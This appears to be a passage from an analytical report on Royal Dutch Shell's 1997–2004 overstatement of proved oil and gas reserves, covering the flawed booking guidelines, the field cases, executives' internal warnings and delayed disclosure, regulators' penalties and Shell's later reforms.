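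The first two gaps let Shell count gas that nobody had agreed to buy, from fields it had not yet decided to develop. Shell realised by the end of 2001 that its guidelines fell short on both points, but did not change them until September 2003. From then on, it required a final investment decision for any significant project and evidence of an existing market, such as a sales agreement.

At the Kashagan field in Kazakhstan, Corrib in Ireland, Tempa Rossa in Italy and the Waddenzee fields in the Netherlands, Shell booked reserves that depended on permits or licences it could not be reasonably certain of getting.

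Shell's advice on de-booking probably did the most to prolong the overstatement. Shell told staff to "minimize fluctuations" in proved reserves, but Rule 4-10 requires a company, at its next report, to remove any barrels that no longer qualify. The SEC found that Shell's approach kept doubtful reserves on the books in all but the most extreme cases.

Shell acknowledged in its amended report that staff sometimes applied guideline changes only to new bookings. A field booked under a loose rule could therefore stay on the books after Shell tightened the rule.

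The law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell investigated the misbooking for the committee of directors that oversaw Shell's audits. According to its summary in Shell's *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (2004), the firm concluded that the guidelines blurred the line between the estimates Shell used for its own decisions and the ones it owed the SEC. It also found them too long and unclear to be much use to reservoir engineers. Some of the misbooking may therefore have been due to confusion, at least among the people filling in the forms.

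### Gorgon

Explorers discovered Gorgon, a giant gas field off the north-west coast of Australia, in 1980. Natural gas is much harder to ship than oil. To sell it overseas, a company has to build an expensive plant that cools the gas into a liquid, and normally wants buyers under long contracts first.

Shell booked over 550 million boe of proved reserves at Gorgon in 1997. The SEC found that Shell had indications of interest from one prospective buyer, but no sales contract, firm development plan or final investment decision. Shell's guidelines at the time required only an "expectation of availability of markets". Davis Polk thought that the booking arguably met this loose test for a brief period, but that it never met the SEC's standard of reasonable certainty. The investigators found no written record of who had decided to book the field or why.

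By 1999, the Asian economic crisis had at least delayed any sale. That year the field's operator found signs of more gas, and Shell decided not to add it to proved reserves because there was no market for it. Shell kept the 550 million boe it had already booked, although the same reasoning applied to them.

In March 2000 regional management told Shell's Australian company to consider de-booking Gorgon gradually, for example as Shell booked new reserves at the Sunrise gas field in the Timor Sea, so that the two changes would offset each other in the published total. Shell never made the Sunrise bookings. In September 2002, Shell's Group Reserves Coordinator, who oversaw the reserves figures at head office, concluded that Gorgon should stay booked unless it became "absolutely clear that development will not proceed in a reasonable time frame". This reversed the burden of proof, because Rule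 4-10 requires a company to be reasonably certain that it will recover the gas, and the coordinator's test kept the gas booked until Shell was certain that it would not.

By December 2002 staff were calling Gorgon a "dodgy" booking that failed even Shell's own guidelines. A later coordinator told Davis Polk that it had long "stuck out like a sore thumb" but was "too big to swallow". Shell produced about 1.5 billion boe a year, judging by the SEC's figures for a later booking, so removing Gorgon would have cut one year's reserves replacement ratio by nearly 40 percentage points.

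None of Shell's partners in Gorgon had booked any proved reserves there, and Shell learned this between 1999 and 2003. The trade journalist Dittrick reported that an executive of ChevronTexaco, the operator, confirmed publicly in 2004 that his company had booked none. She also reported that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie thought questions about Gorgon "undoubtedly would have been raised at the time" if Shell had published a more detailed breakdown of its reserves. That seems right, because an outsider who could see the figures for Gorgon could have found the discrepancy just by comparing two companies' reports.

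### Nigeria

Shell's onshore and shallow-water business in Nigeria, the Shell Petroleum Development Company (SPDC), had been producing oil for decades, but it had booked more reserves than it could produce before its licences ran out.

Suppose a company with ten years left on its licence produces 60 million barrels a year and has booked reserves of 1,000 million. Unless it can count on a renewal, it must either cut the reserves figure to 600 million or forecast that production will rise to an average of 100 million a year. If it chooses the forecast, it is working back from the reserves figure to the production that would justify it.

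In January 2000, the heads of exploration and production heard in a presentation that perhaps more than 600 million boe of SPDC's proved reserves depended on unrealistic forecasts, which appeared to have been "reverse engineered" to support the reserves. The forecasts assumed a more stable Nigerian economy, a bigger production quota for Shell, and a bigger quota for Nigeria from OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The SEC considered all three assumptions unreasonable because SPDC produced well below its projections throughout the period. The assumptions also conflicted with the words "existing economic and operating conditions" in the 1978 rule.

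Shell's managers responded by freezing new bookings in SPDC, but they didn't remove any old ones. This made sense only if production was about to rise steeply, and production did not rise that way.

In late 2002 and early 2003 Nigerian and American lawyers advised Shell that it had the equivalent of a legal right to have its licences extended. If they were correct, Shell could have counted oil that it would produce after the current licences expired, but it would still have needed projects to produce that oil. In September 2003 an internal review found that SPDC's proved reserves exceeded what the projects in its business plans could support by about 750 million boe. In November the reviewers added to that excess another 800 million boe from projects too immature to qualify under Shell's own guidelines.

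Nigeria's government also gave oil companies a tax credit for each barrel of reserves they booked, from 1991 until a new government scrapped the scheme in 2000, according to The Independent's *Shell chief faces Nigerian challenge*. Larger reserves helped Nigeria argue for a bigger OPEC quota. Press reports in 2004 claimed that Shell was reluctant to cut its Nigerian figures for fear of upsetting the government and losing bonuses, which Nigeria denied. The scheme gives a plausible reason for SPDC to have booked a lot in the 1990s, but it can't explain why the reserves were still booked in 2003, three years after the credits ended.

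### Oman

Shell owned 34% of Petroleum Development Oman, the company that ran Oman's main fields, and was its technical adviser. The Omani government owned 60%.

At the end of 2000 the two companies applied the 1998 guidelines to Oman's mature fields and raised both developed and undeveloped proved reserves to the expectation figure. Shell's share of the increase was 251 million boe. Davis Polk found that Shell had encouraged the increase from the "top down" and that nobody had done enough technical work to support it. It probably accounts for most of the gap between the 69% replacement ratio Shell reported for 2000 and the corrected 50%.

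Production began to fall steeply in mid-2001, only months later. The Omani company withdrew its long-term business plan for 2002, which was highly unusual. Oman had paid Shell fees for booking expectation reserves, Shell's most likely estimate, and the Omani government now questioned those reserves too. Shell agreed to give back $30 million as a "down payment" on an expected refund. Shell was conceding to the Omani government that its most likely estimate might be too high, after telling American investors that most of the same oil was reasonably certain.

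With Shell's encouragement, the Omani company then adopted what it called an "aspirational" production forecast. During 2002 Shell learned that the proved figures would hold only if production stayed level until the licence expired in 2012. Ten years of level production would yield ten times the current annual output, while a continuous decline of 10% a year would yield 6.3 times, more than a third less. Shell still reported its share as proved at the end of 2002.

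Shell eventually removed 393 million boe in Oman, considerably more than it had added in 2000. Of this, 144 million belonged to projects that were not mature enough to count, and the other 249 million had no supporting project.

### Brunei and Kashagan

Davis Polk investigated four areas where Shell had withdrawn at least 300 million boe each, including Brunei. There, it found that some of the oil and gas was uneconomic to develop, and that Shell had booked other volumes well before any final investment decision, when its guidelines didn't require one. According to Mondaq, Watts's lawyers traced some of the removed reserves in Brunei back to 1986. Shell knew that some of these "legacy" volumes did not qualify and was de-booking them slowly to avoid "major swings" in the total.

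In September 2002, Shell made a new booking of 380 million boe at Kashagan, an oil field in the Caspian Sea off Kazakhstan, although it did not expect to make a final investment decision until 2003 at the earliest. The booking raised its reserve replacement ratio for 2002 by about 26 percentage points. By then, Shell had known for at least eight months that its rules on commitment fell short of the SEC's, so the vagueness of the 1978 rule excuses this booking much less than it might excuse Brunei.

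### The Group Reserves Auditor

Shell's internal audit of its reserves should have caught these bookings, but its Group Reserves Auditor was a retired Shell petroleum engineer who worked part-time and had no staff. In 2004, Shell and outside consultants had to review almost 300 fields to cover 90% of the company's reserves.

According to the SEC, the auditor made brief visits to a handful of operating units a year, reaching each unit at most once every four years. After each visit he rated the unit's systems, its compliance with Shell's guidelines and its response to the audit as "good", "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". He started in January 1999 and gave his first "unsatisfactory" in September 2003, to SPDC.

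Shell's reserves auditor was an experienced reservoir engineer, but the company gave him little or no training in auditing or in the SEC's rules. He could not make an operating unit change its figures, and he reported to the managers of exploration and production, whose figures he was checking.

Perhaps the most basic flaw was the standard the auditor applied. He checked reserves against Shell's own guidelines as much as against the SEC's rule, so a unit that followed the guidelines closely could earn a good rating even if it booked gas that had no buyer. Adding auditors would not have helped much while they applied the same standard.

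He did sometimes warn managers. In February 2000 he reported that SPDC could justify its reserves only with "significant aspirational upturns" in production, and he repeated the warning in his next two annual reports. In January 2002 he wrote that Shell's practice for new fields was in some cases too lenient. Managers read these reports but left the reserves in place.

At other times he helped to keep doubtful reserves on the books. In October 2000 he supported keeping Gorgon booked when local technical staff wanted to de-book it. He let some bookings stand because he was more "bullish" about the projects than the managers responsible for them. The SEC also found that he advised local managers to submit development plans they were unlikely to carry out, solely to support booking uneconomic projects. It linked his lack of independence to a booking of about 75 million boe at Block 18 in Angola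 in 2001. In Oman he advised against de-booking reserves, 40% of which did not comply.

He later gave his own explanation, which Shell published with the Davis Polk summary. In his early years, when he pointed out conflicts with SEC rules, the reserves coordinator and the operating units told him that they had to follow only Shell's guidelines. He thought he should have been more forceful, but said "it would probably have cost me my job in those days".

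Watts's lawyers objected to blaming him. KPMG, one of Shell's external auditors, had confirmed the competence and independence of Shell's internal reserves auditor in a three-page opinion in December 2002. This helps Watts to argue that he relied on the system in good faith, but KPMG's opinion looks weak, because Shell's organisation chart would have shown that the reserves auditor answered to the people he audited.

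### Bonus scorecards

Shell based pay partly on "scorecards", lists of targets for an employee or unit, and reserves replacement was one of the targets. There is little evidence, however, that people booked doubtful reserves to earn bonuses.

Davis Polk devoted a section of its 463-page report to the scorecards, but Shell published only the summary and recommendations because American authorities asked it to withhold the full text while they investigated. The published part doesn't say how much of anyone's bonus depended on reserves. Davis Polk recommended removing reserves from the scorecards because a "perception" had arisen that the scorecards influenced behaviour, and called it "irrelevant" whether the effect was material. This is a sensible precaution, but the perception doesn't establish that bonuses changed behaviour. The SEC also did not list pay among the causes of the overstatement.

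The 1998 guidelines are a simpler explanation for several of the increases. They told operating units to raise their figures in mature fields, so units would have done so with or without a bonus. Some bookings in Brunei date from the 1980s, and nothing published ties them to a scorecard.

Incentives better explain the failure to de-book, since removing a predecessor's bad booking lowered the current manager's replacement ratio. Davis Polk found that Shell rotated people through key jobs so quickly that controls failed, and recommended longer postings. The person who booked a field had therefore often moved on by the time doubts arose. Shell admitted in its amended report that executives and employees had encouraged booking and discouraged de-booking.

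The evidence that the company's replacement ratio target created pressure is much stronger. Managers set up the 1997 team after several years of weak ratios, rejected a method partly because it would not raise the total, and tried to pair Gorgon's removal with new bookings. In 2006 Shell announced that it would stop focusing on the ratio as a performance target, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Regulatory rulings on Shell's reserves* (2006).

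### Which bookings were defensible

Competent engineers could disagree about whether some of the reserves Shell withdrew were proved. In the Oil & Gas Journal, Demirmen, the former Shell engineer, used figures Shell had released to sort the first 3.9 billion boe by the reason for withdrawal.

| Reason for removal | Billion boe | Of which undeveloped |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in producing areas not mature enough | 2.3 | 2.2 |
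| No commitment to develop frontier fields | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Depth limit and year-end prices | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The bookings in the last row are the most excusable. Demirmen assumed that Shell had pressure data to support booking oil below the lowest known hydrocarbons. Engineers routinely accept such data, but the SEC's rule at the time did not allow it. Shell's engineers may well have been right that the oil was there, but the rule was clear enough that they should have known it didn't count as proved.

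The price adjustments were mostly beyond anyone's control. In some countries a company recovers its costs by taking a share of the oil. If it has $300 million to recover, it is entitled to 15 million barrels at $20 each but only 10 million at $30. Its proved reserves therefore fall when the oil price rises, even if nothing in the field has changed. Demirmen called this an accounting adjustment that Shell probably could not have foreseen when it booked the oil.

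Companies that shared frontier fields booked them differently, although they applied, or claimed to apply, the same definition. Total, one of Shell's partners at Kashagan, apparently booked reserves there in 2002 and did not intend to remove them. Demirmen thought Shell had been too conservative in de-booking the field, which its partners had already declared commercial. At Ormen Lange, a gas field off Norway, BP and Norsk Hydro appear to have booked about four times as much as Shell in proportion to their stakes, while Statoil booked about the same as Shell.

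Watts's lawyers relied on this kind of disagreement, arguing that estimating proved reserves requires subjective judgments on which experts may reasonably differ, and that the 2001 guidance was not binding. Both points are fair, and they help his case on Ormen Lange and perhaps on bookings from before 2000, when the SEC had not spelled out that a company had to be committed to a project.

They don't excuse Gorgon after 1999, because the 1978 rule already required reserves to be recoverable under existing economic conditions, and Shell itself had decided that there was no market for the field's additional gas. They also don't excuse Oman's 249 million boe or Nigeria's first 750 million, because there was no project to judge. Nigeria's other 800 million boe failed even Shell's own, looser guidelines. Together with Oman's 144 million boe from immature projects, these volumes come to about 2.5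 billion boe. That is more than half of the 4.47 billion Shell withdrew, if it removed all of the Nigerian volumes that its reviewers identified. Demirmen, who did not have the SEC's findings in 2004, guessed that Nigeria's problem was aggressive use of seismic data, which would have been easier to excuse.

Shell pointed out that the oil and gas were still there, and Malcolm Brinded, the new head of exploration and production, expected to book about 85% of the withdrawn volumes as proved within a decade. He may have been right, but this is a weak defence of the original bookings. Proved reserves are a claim about how certain a company is on the date of its report, so a field it will probably develop in ten years does not qualify today.

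By 2006 Demirmen had concluded that the failings were largely those of managers rather than technical staff. The Gorgon and Oman cases support this conclusion, since local engineers wanted to de-book Gorgon and the increase in Oman came from management. Nigeria is less clear. Managers left the reserves on the books after the warning of January 2000, but technical staff may have prepared the forecasts that made them look producible.

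## 2002 to 2009: Shell's delayed correction and its penalties

Shell's top managers received a written estimate of the reserves problem on 11 February 2002, almost two years before investors heard about it. Walter van de Vijver, the head of exploration and production, sent it to the Committee of Managing Directors, which ran the group for its two parent companies. Watts, who chaired the committee, had run exploration and production until van de Vijver took over in mid-2001. Shell had booked many of the doubtful reserves under Watts, so a large correction would have reflected badly on him.

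### The warnings of 2002

Van de Vijver's note listed 2.3 billion boe of proved reserves at risk, about 12% of the total Shell had reported for the end of 2001. Roughly 1 billion was in projects such as Gorgon, Ormen Lange and the Waddenzee fields, which environmental, political or commercial obstacles might stop altogether. The other 1.3 billion was in Nigeria, Oman and Abu Dhabi, where Shell's licences might expire before it could produce the oil.

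The note's estimate covered only about half of the overstatement at the end of 2001, which Shell's corrected figures put at 4.53 billion boe. Even so, investors would have wanted to know that 12% of the reserves were in doubt. Van de Vijver did not recommend removing any of those reserves. Two weeks later, according to the SEC, he asked his colleagues not to let the "high profile issues" of production growth and reserves replacement overshadow his division's results for 2001.

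Watts asked for a fuller presentation. On 28 May, before receiving it, he emailed van de Vijver to say he hoped the review would consider "all ways and means" of reaching a replacement ratio above 100% for 2002, "leaving no stone unturned". A correction would have made that ratio very hard to achieve. Shell produced about 1.5 billion boe a year, so if it had de-booked 2.3 billion, it would have needed to add about 3.8 billion elsewhere to reach 100%.

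The committee discussed the matter on 22 July 2002 and decided to wait. According to its minutes, Shell was unlikely to have to de-book anything in the short term, although reserves at risk could not "remain on the books indefinitely" if projects made little progress. Van de Vijver's paper for the meeting calculated that without the Gorgon and Nigerian bookings, Shell's ten-year replacement ratio would have been 88% instead of 102%. But Davis Polk, in the summary that Shell published, found that he had dropped February's warning about non-compliance with the SEC's rules. The law firm described the strategy as an attempt "to play for time" until new discoveries, licence extensions or maturing projects made the excess immaterial.

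Delaying the correction might have worked if Shell had found enough oil, but it also depended on rising production in Nigeria and Oman, where output was disappointing. Shell would still have broken the rules in the meantime, because each annual report has to be accurate as of its own date.

Van de Vijver became blunter in September. On the 2nd, he told the committee that "the market can only be 'fooled'" if Shell had high credibility, a real supply of new projects or improving figures, and that it was struggling on all three. He copied in Judith Boynton, the group's chief financial officer. In a confidential note for his own files that month, he wrote that Shell had inflated both its reserves replacement and its production growth.

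Van de Vijver and Watts then met privately over dinner. Watts wrote to him in October that he was "not contemplating a change in the external promise", meaning the targets Shell had given investors, including a 100% replacement ratio. Van de Vijver answered on 22 October 2002 that he was "sick and tired about arguing about the hard facts" and could not perform miracles. He added that if he interpreted the disclosure requirements literally, "we would have a real problem". He mentioned the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress had passed that July after the Enron scandal and which makes executives certify their companies' reports.

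In November 2002 he told his staff that they would not have submitted their business plan if they "could have been honest about past failures", which he said included "reserves manipulation". The next month he asked the Group Reserves Coordinator what would happen if Shell de-booked every questionable barrel. Shell still reported the reserves as proved in its annual report for 2002.

### The fuel and flare offset

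By the summer of 2003 staff had compiled a "Proved Reserves Exposure Catalogue" listing about 1 billion boe of "exposures" and 1.6 billion of "threats", or 2.6 billion in all. A note to the Committee of Managing Directors on 22 July put the amount potentially at risk at only 1.04 billion, or 5% of proved reserves, and recommended no action. It argued that Shell could roughly offset this amount with gas it had never counted.

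Oil and gas producers burn some gas on site to run their pumps and compressors, and they burn off or vent some that they cannot use. Shell left this "fuel and flare" gas out of its published reserves. The argument was that if this gas amounted to about 1 billion boe, omitting it had roughly offset Shell's overstatement, so the total was about right.

This argument was weak even if the volumes were correct. The offset covered the exposures but none of the threats. It also set gas that would earn no revenue against oil and gas that investors expected Shell to sell. Finding uncounted gas elsewhere does not make an unproved field comply with Rule 4-10, although a correct total would have misled investors less.

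The volumes were also wrong. On 20 October 2003, staff told van de Vijver that the offset was only about 300 million boe, though they did not yet understand why. That amount was less than a third of the exposures it was meant to cancel.

The next day the Group Audit Committee met. Its members were outside directors who had asked for a briefing on proved reserves, and their papers included a note from August stating that the offset covered "much, if not all" of the potential exposure. The SEC found that the exploration and production staff at the meeting left out three things they had learned since writing it:

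- The Group Reserves Auditor had rated reserves reporting in Nigeria "unsatisfactory".
- A review in Nigeria had found a large gap between the proved reserves and the projects that supported them.
- The fuel and flare estimate had collapsed.

The August note may have been accurate when staff wrote it, but by October the directors were relying on an offset that management knew had mostly disappeared. The directors were best placed to overrule Watts and van de Vijver, but they did not have this information.

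### November and December 2003

On 8 November 2003, van de Vijver wrote to a colleague that the year's replacement ratio was "the most important share price 'influencer'", and that the market did not know Shell was still affected by its aggressive past bookings. The next day he emailed Watts that he was "becoming sick and tired about lying about the extent of our reserves issues" and about the downward revisions Shell needed to make.

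This email and the one from October 2002 both contain the words "sick and tired", but they are evidence of different things. In 2002 van de Vijver was mainly complaining about targets he could not meet, and he raised the disclosure rules as a hypothetical problem. In 2003 he told the chairman that he had been lying. He had just received a performance review he thought unfair, and may have exaggerated out of anger. But he had also seen the results from Nigeria by then, and Shell's later corrections supported what he said about the reserves. Davis Polk found that Watts told nobody about the 2003 email until late December or early January.

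In late November, Van de Vijver told the Group Reserves Coordinator that he would prefer to restate the reserves and remove all the old bookings "to allow for a clean start". This was incompatible with meeting the year's replacement target, yet at about the same time he warned his senior executives that missing the target would be "an enormous blow" to Shell's credibility.

A legal memorandum of 2 December 2003 made it much harder for Shell to keep waiting. Staff in exploration and production had written it as a script for van de Vijver. They assumed that about 2.3 billion boe did not comply and that this was material, meaning that investors would care about it. They advised that once Shell's management accepted these two points, the company had to tell all investors immediately rather than wait for its next annual report in April 2004, and that staying silent would violate American securities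 law.

Van de Vijver replied the same day that the document was "absolute dynamite, not at all what I expected and needs to be destroyed". Its author went to Shell's in-house lawyers, who made sure copies survived and sent notices telling staff to preserve documents. Someone deleted the electronic copy from van de Vijver's inbox.

The 2.3 billion boe was about the same amount he had reported to the committee in February 2002, and the reserves had been just as doubtful for the 22 months since. By December 2003 Shell also had the Nigerian findings and written advice that waiting would break the law.

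Managers then argued about how to explain the correction. Van de Vijver refused to accept "cover-up stories" that the bookings had been acceptable when made and became unacceptable only when Shell understood the rules better. He also asked whether Shell could validly claim that it had only recently discovered the problems in Oman and Nigeria. But at a press conference on 5 February 2004, he attributed the correction to the "shock outcome" of the 2003 reviews in those two countries.

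### Four announcements

On 9 January 2004, Shell announced that it was moving 3.9 billion barrels of oil equivalent, 20% of its proved reserves, out of the proved category. *Proved reserve recategorisation following internal review* (2004) included the words "No material effect on financial statements" in its heading. Shell said it expected to rebook most of the reserves as proved as its projects matured.

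Some shareholders criticised Watts for not taking part in the conference call with investors that day. Shares in Shell Transport, the British parent company, fell from 401 pence to 371, cutting its market value by about £2.9 billion, according to the FSA's *UK’s Financial Services Authority Fines Shell £17,000,000 For Market Abuse* (2004). Demirmen later put the total loss in Shell's market value at $15 billion.

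Three more announcements followed, and all four concerned reserves at the end of 2002.

| Date in 2004 | Withdrawn (billion boe) | Total to date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | 3.9 | 3.9 | Projects not mature enough, with the largest effect in Nigeria and Australia |
| 18 March | 0.25 | About 4.15 | First results of a wider review with outside engineers |
| 19 April | 0.3 | 4.35 | The rest of that review, mostly the use of technical data |
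| 24 May | 0.12 | 4.47 | Royalties on Canadian properties |

The total rose from 3.9 to 4.35 billion because Shell reviewed more fields. In March it hired Ryder Scott, a reserves consultancy, to help check fields that held 40% of its reserves, and by April the review covered almost 300 fields and 90% of reserves. The first three amounts add up to 4.45 billion rather than 4.35 billion. Shell counted the January volumes only "insofar as they relate to 2002", and rounding may account for some of the gap.

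The reviewers also caught some errors before Shell booked the reserves. *Shell cuts reserves again, postpones annual report until May* (Dittrick, 2004) reported that Shell had planned to book 256 million boe at Ormen Lange for the end of 2003, but cut this to about 90 million because its engineers had used seismic images to define the proved area between wells without the supporting evidence the SEC wanted. Shell did not change its forecast of the field's production or costs.

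The last step concerned royalties rather than geology or commitment. A producer usually owes the owner of the oil a royalty, a share of production that it may hand over in oil or in cash. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Royal Dutch/Shell trims its 2002 reserves again* (2004), the May increase came from royalties that Shell paid in cash on certain Canadian properties. Shell had apparently been counting the royalty barrels as its own. Consistent with this, The Irish Times' *Shell issues final restatement of reserves* reported that Shell also reduced its stated 2003 production by 9 million boe.

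Investors also wondered about other companies' reserves. Two Deutsche Bank analysts quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal (2004) thought it legitimate to question BP's, because BP had reported an average replacement ratio of 211% for 2000 to 2002, almost double its ten-year record. BP said it was not revising anything. Some smaller companies, such as El Paso, cut their figures. The other large companies maintained that their bookings were proper, but Demirmen pointed out that nobody could confirm this without an outside audit.

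### The restated figures

Shell filed corrected figures on 2 July 2004. The table gives the SEC's summary of them. Shell did not recalculate the standardized measure, the discounted value of its proved reserves, for years before 1999.

| Year | Overstatement (billion boe) | Share of reported reserves | Cut in standardized measure | Replacement ratio as reported | Replacement ratio corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
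| 1997 | 3.13 | 16% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| 1998 | 3.78 | 18% | n/a | 182% | 134% |
| 1999 | 4.58 | 23% | $7.0 billion (11%) | 56% | −5% |
| 2000 | 4.84 | 25% | $7.2 billion (10%) | 69% | 50% |
| 2001 | 4.53 | 24% | $6.5 billion (13%) | 74% | 97% |
| 2002 | 4.47 | 23% | $6.6 billion (9%) | 117% | 121% |

The error in a year's replacement ratio depends on how much the overstatement changed during that year, not on how large it was. In 1999 the overstatement grew by 0.80 billion boe, about 61% of that year's production, so correcting it lowers the ratio by 61 points, from 56% to −5%. In 2001 the overstatement shrank, so the corrected ratio is higher than the reported one. A company that overstates its reserves by the same amount every year reports an accurate ratio, and an investor who watches only the ratio will not notice the overstatement.

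Shell had told investors that it replaced all the oil and gas it produced from 1998 to 2002, a reserves replacement ratio of 100%, but the corrected ratio was about 80%.

The January 2000 presentation on Nigeria had also given managers a warning about 1999, the worst year, by putting Shell's replacement ratio at 37%. The SEC found that the heads of exploration and production "forcefully rejected" this figure and had Shell report 56%. Both numbers were much too high, because the staff who calculated 37% were still counting reserves that Shell later removed.

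The standardized measure for 2002 fell by $6.6 billion, or 9%, although proved reserves fell by 23%. Shell explained that most of the withdrawn barrels were undeveloped or in areas with low profit margins. The measure discounts future cash flows by 10% a year, so a barrel that a company will not produce for ten years adds much less to it than one produced now. The withdrawn barrels had been valued at about $1.50 each, compared with roughly $4.50 for each barrel that Shell kept.

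### Penalties, lawsuits and the investors' fund

The SEC and the FSA settled with Shell on the same day, 24 August 2004. Shell neither admitted nor denied their findings. It paid the SEC a civil penalty of $120 million and a symbolic $1 in returned profits, and promised to spend $5 million on a compliance programme. It paid the FSA £17 million, or about $31 million.

The SEC found that Shell had broken three groups of rules. The first group prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling securities, and proving a violation requires showing that the company acted intentionally or with severe recklessness. The SEC judged Shell's state of mind by that of its officers and concluded that the company had "knowingly or recklessly" reported reserves that did not qualify. The second group requires accurate annual reports. The third group requires accurate records and adequate internal controls,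 and a company can break these rules without intending to.

*US, UK regulators confirm Shell reserves settlement; investigations linger* (Lorenzetti, 2004) reported a suggestion that government officials had warned Shell several times. The warnings described in the SEC's order came from Shell's own staff and reserves auditor. Internal warnings make Shell's conduct look worse than government warnings would, since a company can more easily dismiss an outsider's warning as a misunderstanding of its fields.

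The FSA fined Shell for market abuse, in this case giving investors misleading information, and for breaching the listing rules, which companies on the London Stock Exchange must follow. It called the misconduct "unprecedented" and said the fine would have been significantly higher if Shell had not cooperated.

The penalties were small relative to Shell's profits. Royal Dutch Petroleum, the Dutch parent company, reported that the group earned a record $18.2 billion in 2004, so the two penalties together came to about three days' profit. Demirmen noted that the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb paid $150 million for market abuse the same year, although its profit was little more than a tenth of Shell's. He thought Shell's cooperation might explain the leniency, but doubted that the outcome would deter other oil companies.

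Shareholders also sued. In 2007 Shell agreed to pay about $350 million to investors who had bought its shares outside the United States. In May 2009 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal made the agreement binding on everyone it covered who did not opt out. American investors reached a separate, smaller settlement with Shell in 2008.

The SEC put its penalty into a fund for investors, which began making payments in April 2010, more than six years after the first announcement. NYU Law's *SEC Announces $113.5 Million Distribution in Royal Dutch Shell Fair Fund* (2010) records payments of about $113.5 million to more than 84,000 investors in the United States and 56 other countries, an average of about $1,350 each. These payments and the European settlement together come to about 3% of Demirmen's $15 billion. British investors got nothing from the FSA's fine, because the FSA returned its penalties to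 the financial industry.

### What happened to the executives

Watts and van de Vijver left on 3 March 2004, two days after Davis Polk gave Shell's audit committee its interim findings. Shell said they had submitted their resignations, and press reports used the phrase "mutual consent", but the SEC found that the boards of the two parent companies had asked them to resign. Boynton stepped aside as chief financial officer on 19 April and stayed for a time as an adviser.

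Davis Polk judged Boynton less harshly than the other two. She had done almost nothing herself to look into the aggressive bookings and had relied on Shell's internal checks and external auditors. But the finance chiefs of Shell's businesses did not report to her until late in the period, so Davis Polk thought her responsibility may have exceeded her authority.

Jeroen van der Veer replaced Watts. The boards declared that none of the remaining managing directors bore material responsibility, although van der Veer had sat on the committee that received the notes of February and July 2002. Watts and van de Vijver had both run exploration and production and understood proved reserves better than their colleagues, which was a reason to treat them differently. But the other members did not need that expertise to understand that 2.3 billion barrels might not comply with the SEC's rules.

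No regulator took action against any individual. When the SEC settled with Shell, Harold Degenhardt, the head of its Fort Worth office, said the SEC would now focus on "the people responsible for Shell's failures". The FSA closed its enquiries first. It announced in *UK's Financial Services Authority Closes Enquiries Into Shell Individuals* (2005) that it would take no further action, and gave no reasons. The US Department of Justice decided not to prosecute Shell. On 29 August 2006 the SEC gave notice that it was dropping its case against Watts, and it also cleared Boynton and van de Vijver. The SEC declined to comment, according to the Oil & Gas Journal.

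Watts's lawyer said this vindicated him. Demirmen, writing in the journal, called it an exoneration, which probably goes too far, since a regulator may also drop a case because it doubts it can prove it in court. To win a fraud case against Watts, the SEC would have had to prove what he himself knew or recklessly ignored, and its settlement with Shell did not bind him. But the SEC had based its findings on what Shell's officers knew, so it is odd that none of the officers had to answer for those findings.

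The case for Watts is better than the emails first suggest. His lawyers wrote to the FSA that none of the supposed warnings stated that Shell's reserves were false or that it should de-book them, and that exploration and production had said no de-booking was necessary. The SEC similarly found that van de Vijver's notes to the committee in February 2002 recommended no de-bookings. According to Mondaq, the lawyers also said that Watts set up a thorough review once the committee learned, on 18 November 2003, of the two bad audits in Nigeria and Oman.

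Van de Vijver's private messages to Watts are harder to explain. He wrote to Watts about the disclosure rules in October 2002, emailed him about "early bookings, notably Gorgon and Ormen Lange" in February 2003, and told him about the lying nine days before the date Watts's lawyers emphasise. Watts was also an expert on reserves, so he had less excuse than most chairmen for relying on the auditors.

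Van de Vijver blamed Watts, Boynton and Shell's culture, in which an "unspoken rule" discouraged managers from going directly to board members. Demirmen called van de Vijver a "reluctant hero" without whom the scandal would never have surfaced. He did press the issue for two years when staying quiet would have been easier. But Shell booked Kashagan while he ran exploration and production, he repeatedly failed to recommend de-booking, and he wanted the legal memorandum destroyed. The person who consulted the lawyers about that memorandum deserves at least as much credit.

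Davis Polk's account is the main source for what the two men knew, but it has limits. The firm interviewed more than 90 people in two months, none of them under oath. It could not compel former employees to talk and did not have time to read everything. The emails are the strongest part of its evidence.

### Shell's defence

Watts wrote to Shell's staff on 16 January 2004 that the people concerned had "worked in good faith to the interpretations in use when the bookings were made" and that there was no evidence of misconduct. This may be true of many engineers who followed the guidelines they had, but it is not true of the managers who kept the reserves on the books. Watts himself had received the email about lying two months earlier.

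Shell's better argument was that the correction barely affected its profits. The restatement changed them by an average of just over $100 million a year from 2000 to 2003, less than 1% of earnings. The change was small because most of the withdrawn barrels were undeveloped and had little effect on depletion. Shell's cash flow did not change, and it expected the fields to produce the same amounts at the same times.

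These figures are plausible, and they explain why Shell could say that the effect on its financial statements was immaterial. But investors buy shares in an oil company partly for the oil it has not yet produced, and past profits are a poor guide to that. Van de Vijver thought that the replacement ratio affected the share price more than anything else that year. The rating agency Standard & Poor's lowered Shell's credit rating one notch from AAA, its highest grade, citing weak corporate governance (Oil & Gas Journal, 2004).

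### Remedies

Shell changed who checked its reserves, who approved them and who heard about problems:

- The Committee of Managing Directors now approves all reported reserves every year, and the Group Audit Committee reviews them.
- The Group Reserves Auditor reports to Shell's internal audit department instead of the managers he audits, and can go directly to the Group Audit Committee. He has more staff and regular help from outside experts.
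- Auditors visit every major operating unit each year.
- A global committee approves bookings after engineers from elsewhere in the region have challenged them.
- Technical staff, rather than planners, run reserves reporting.
- The local chief reservoir engineer is responsible for making sure that bookings comply with SEC rules.
- The finance chiefs of Shell's businesses report to the group's chief financial officer, and the legal department has a larger role in disclosure.

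Davis Polk also recommended that lawyers attend meetings of the managing directors, who had discussed possible breaches of securities law without a specialist present. Shell revised its booking guidelines again in June 2005.

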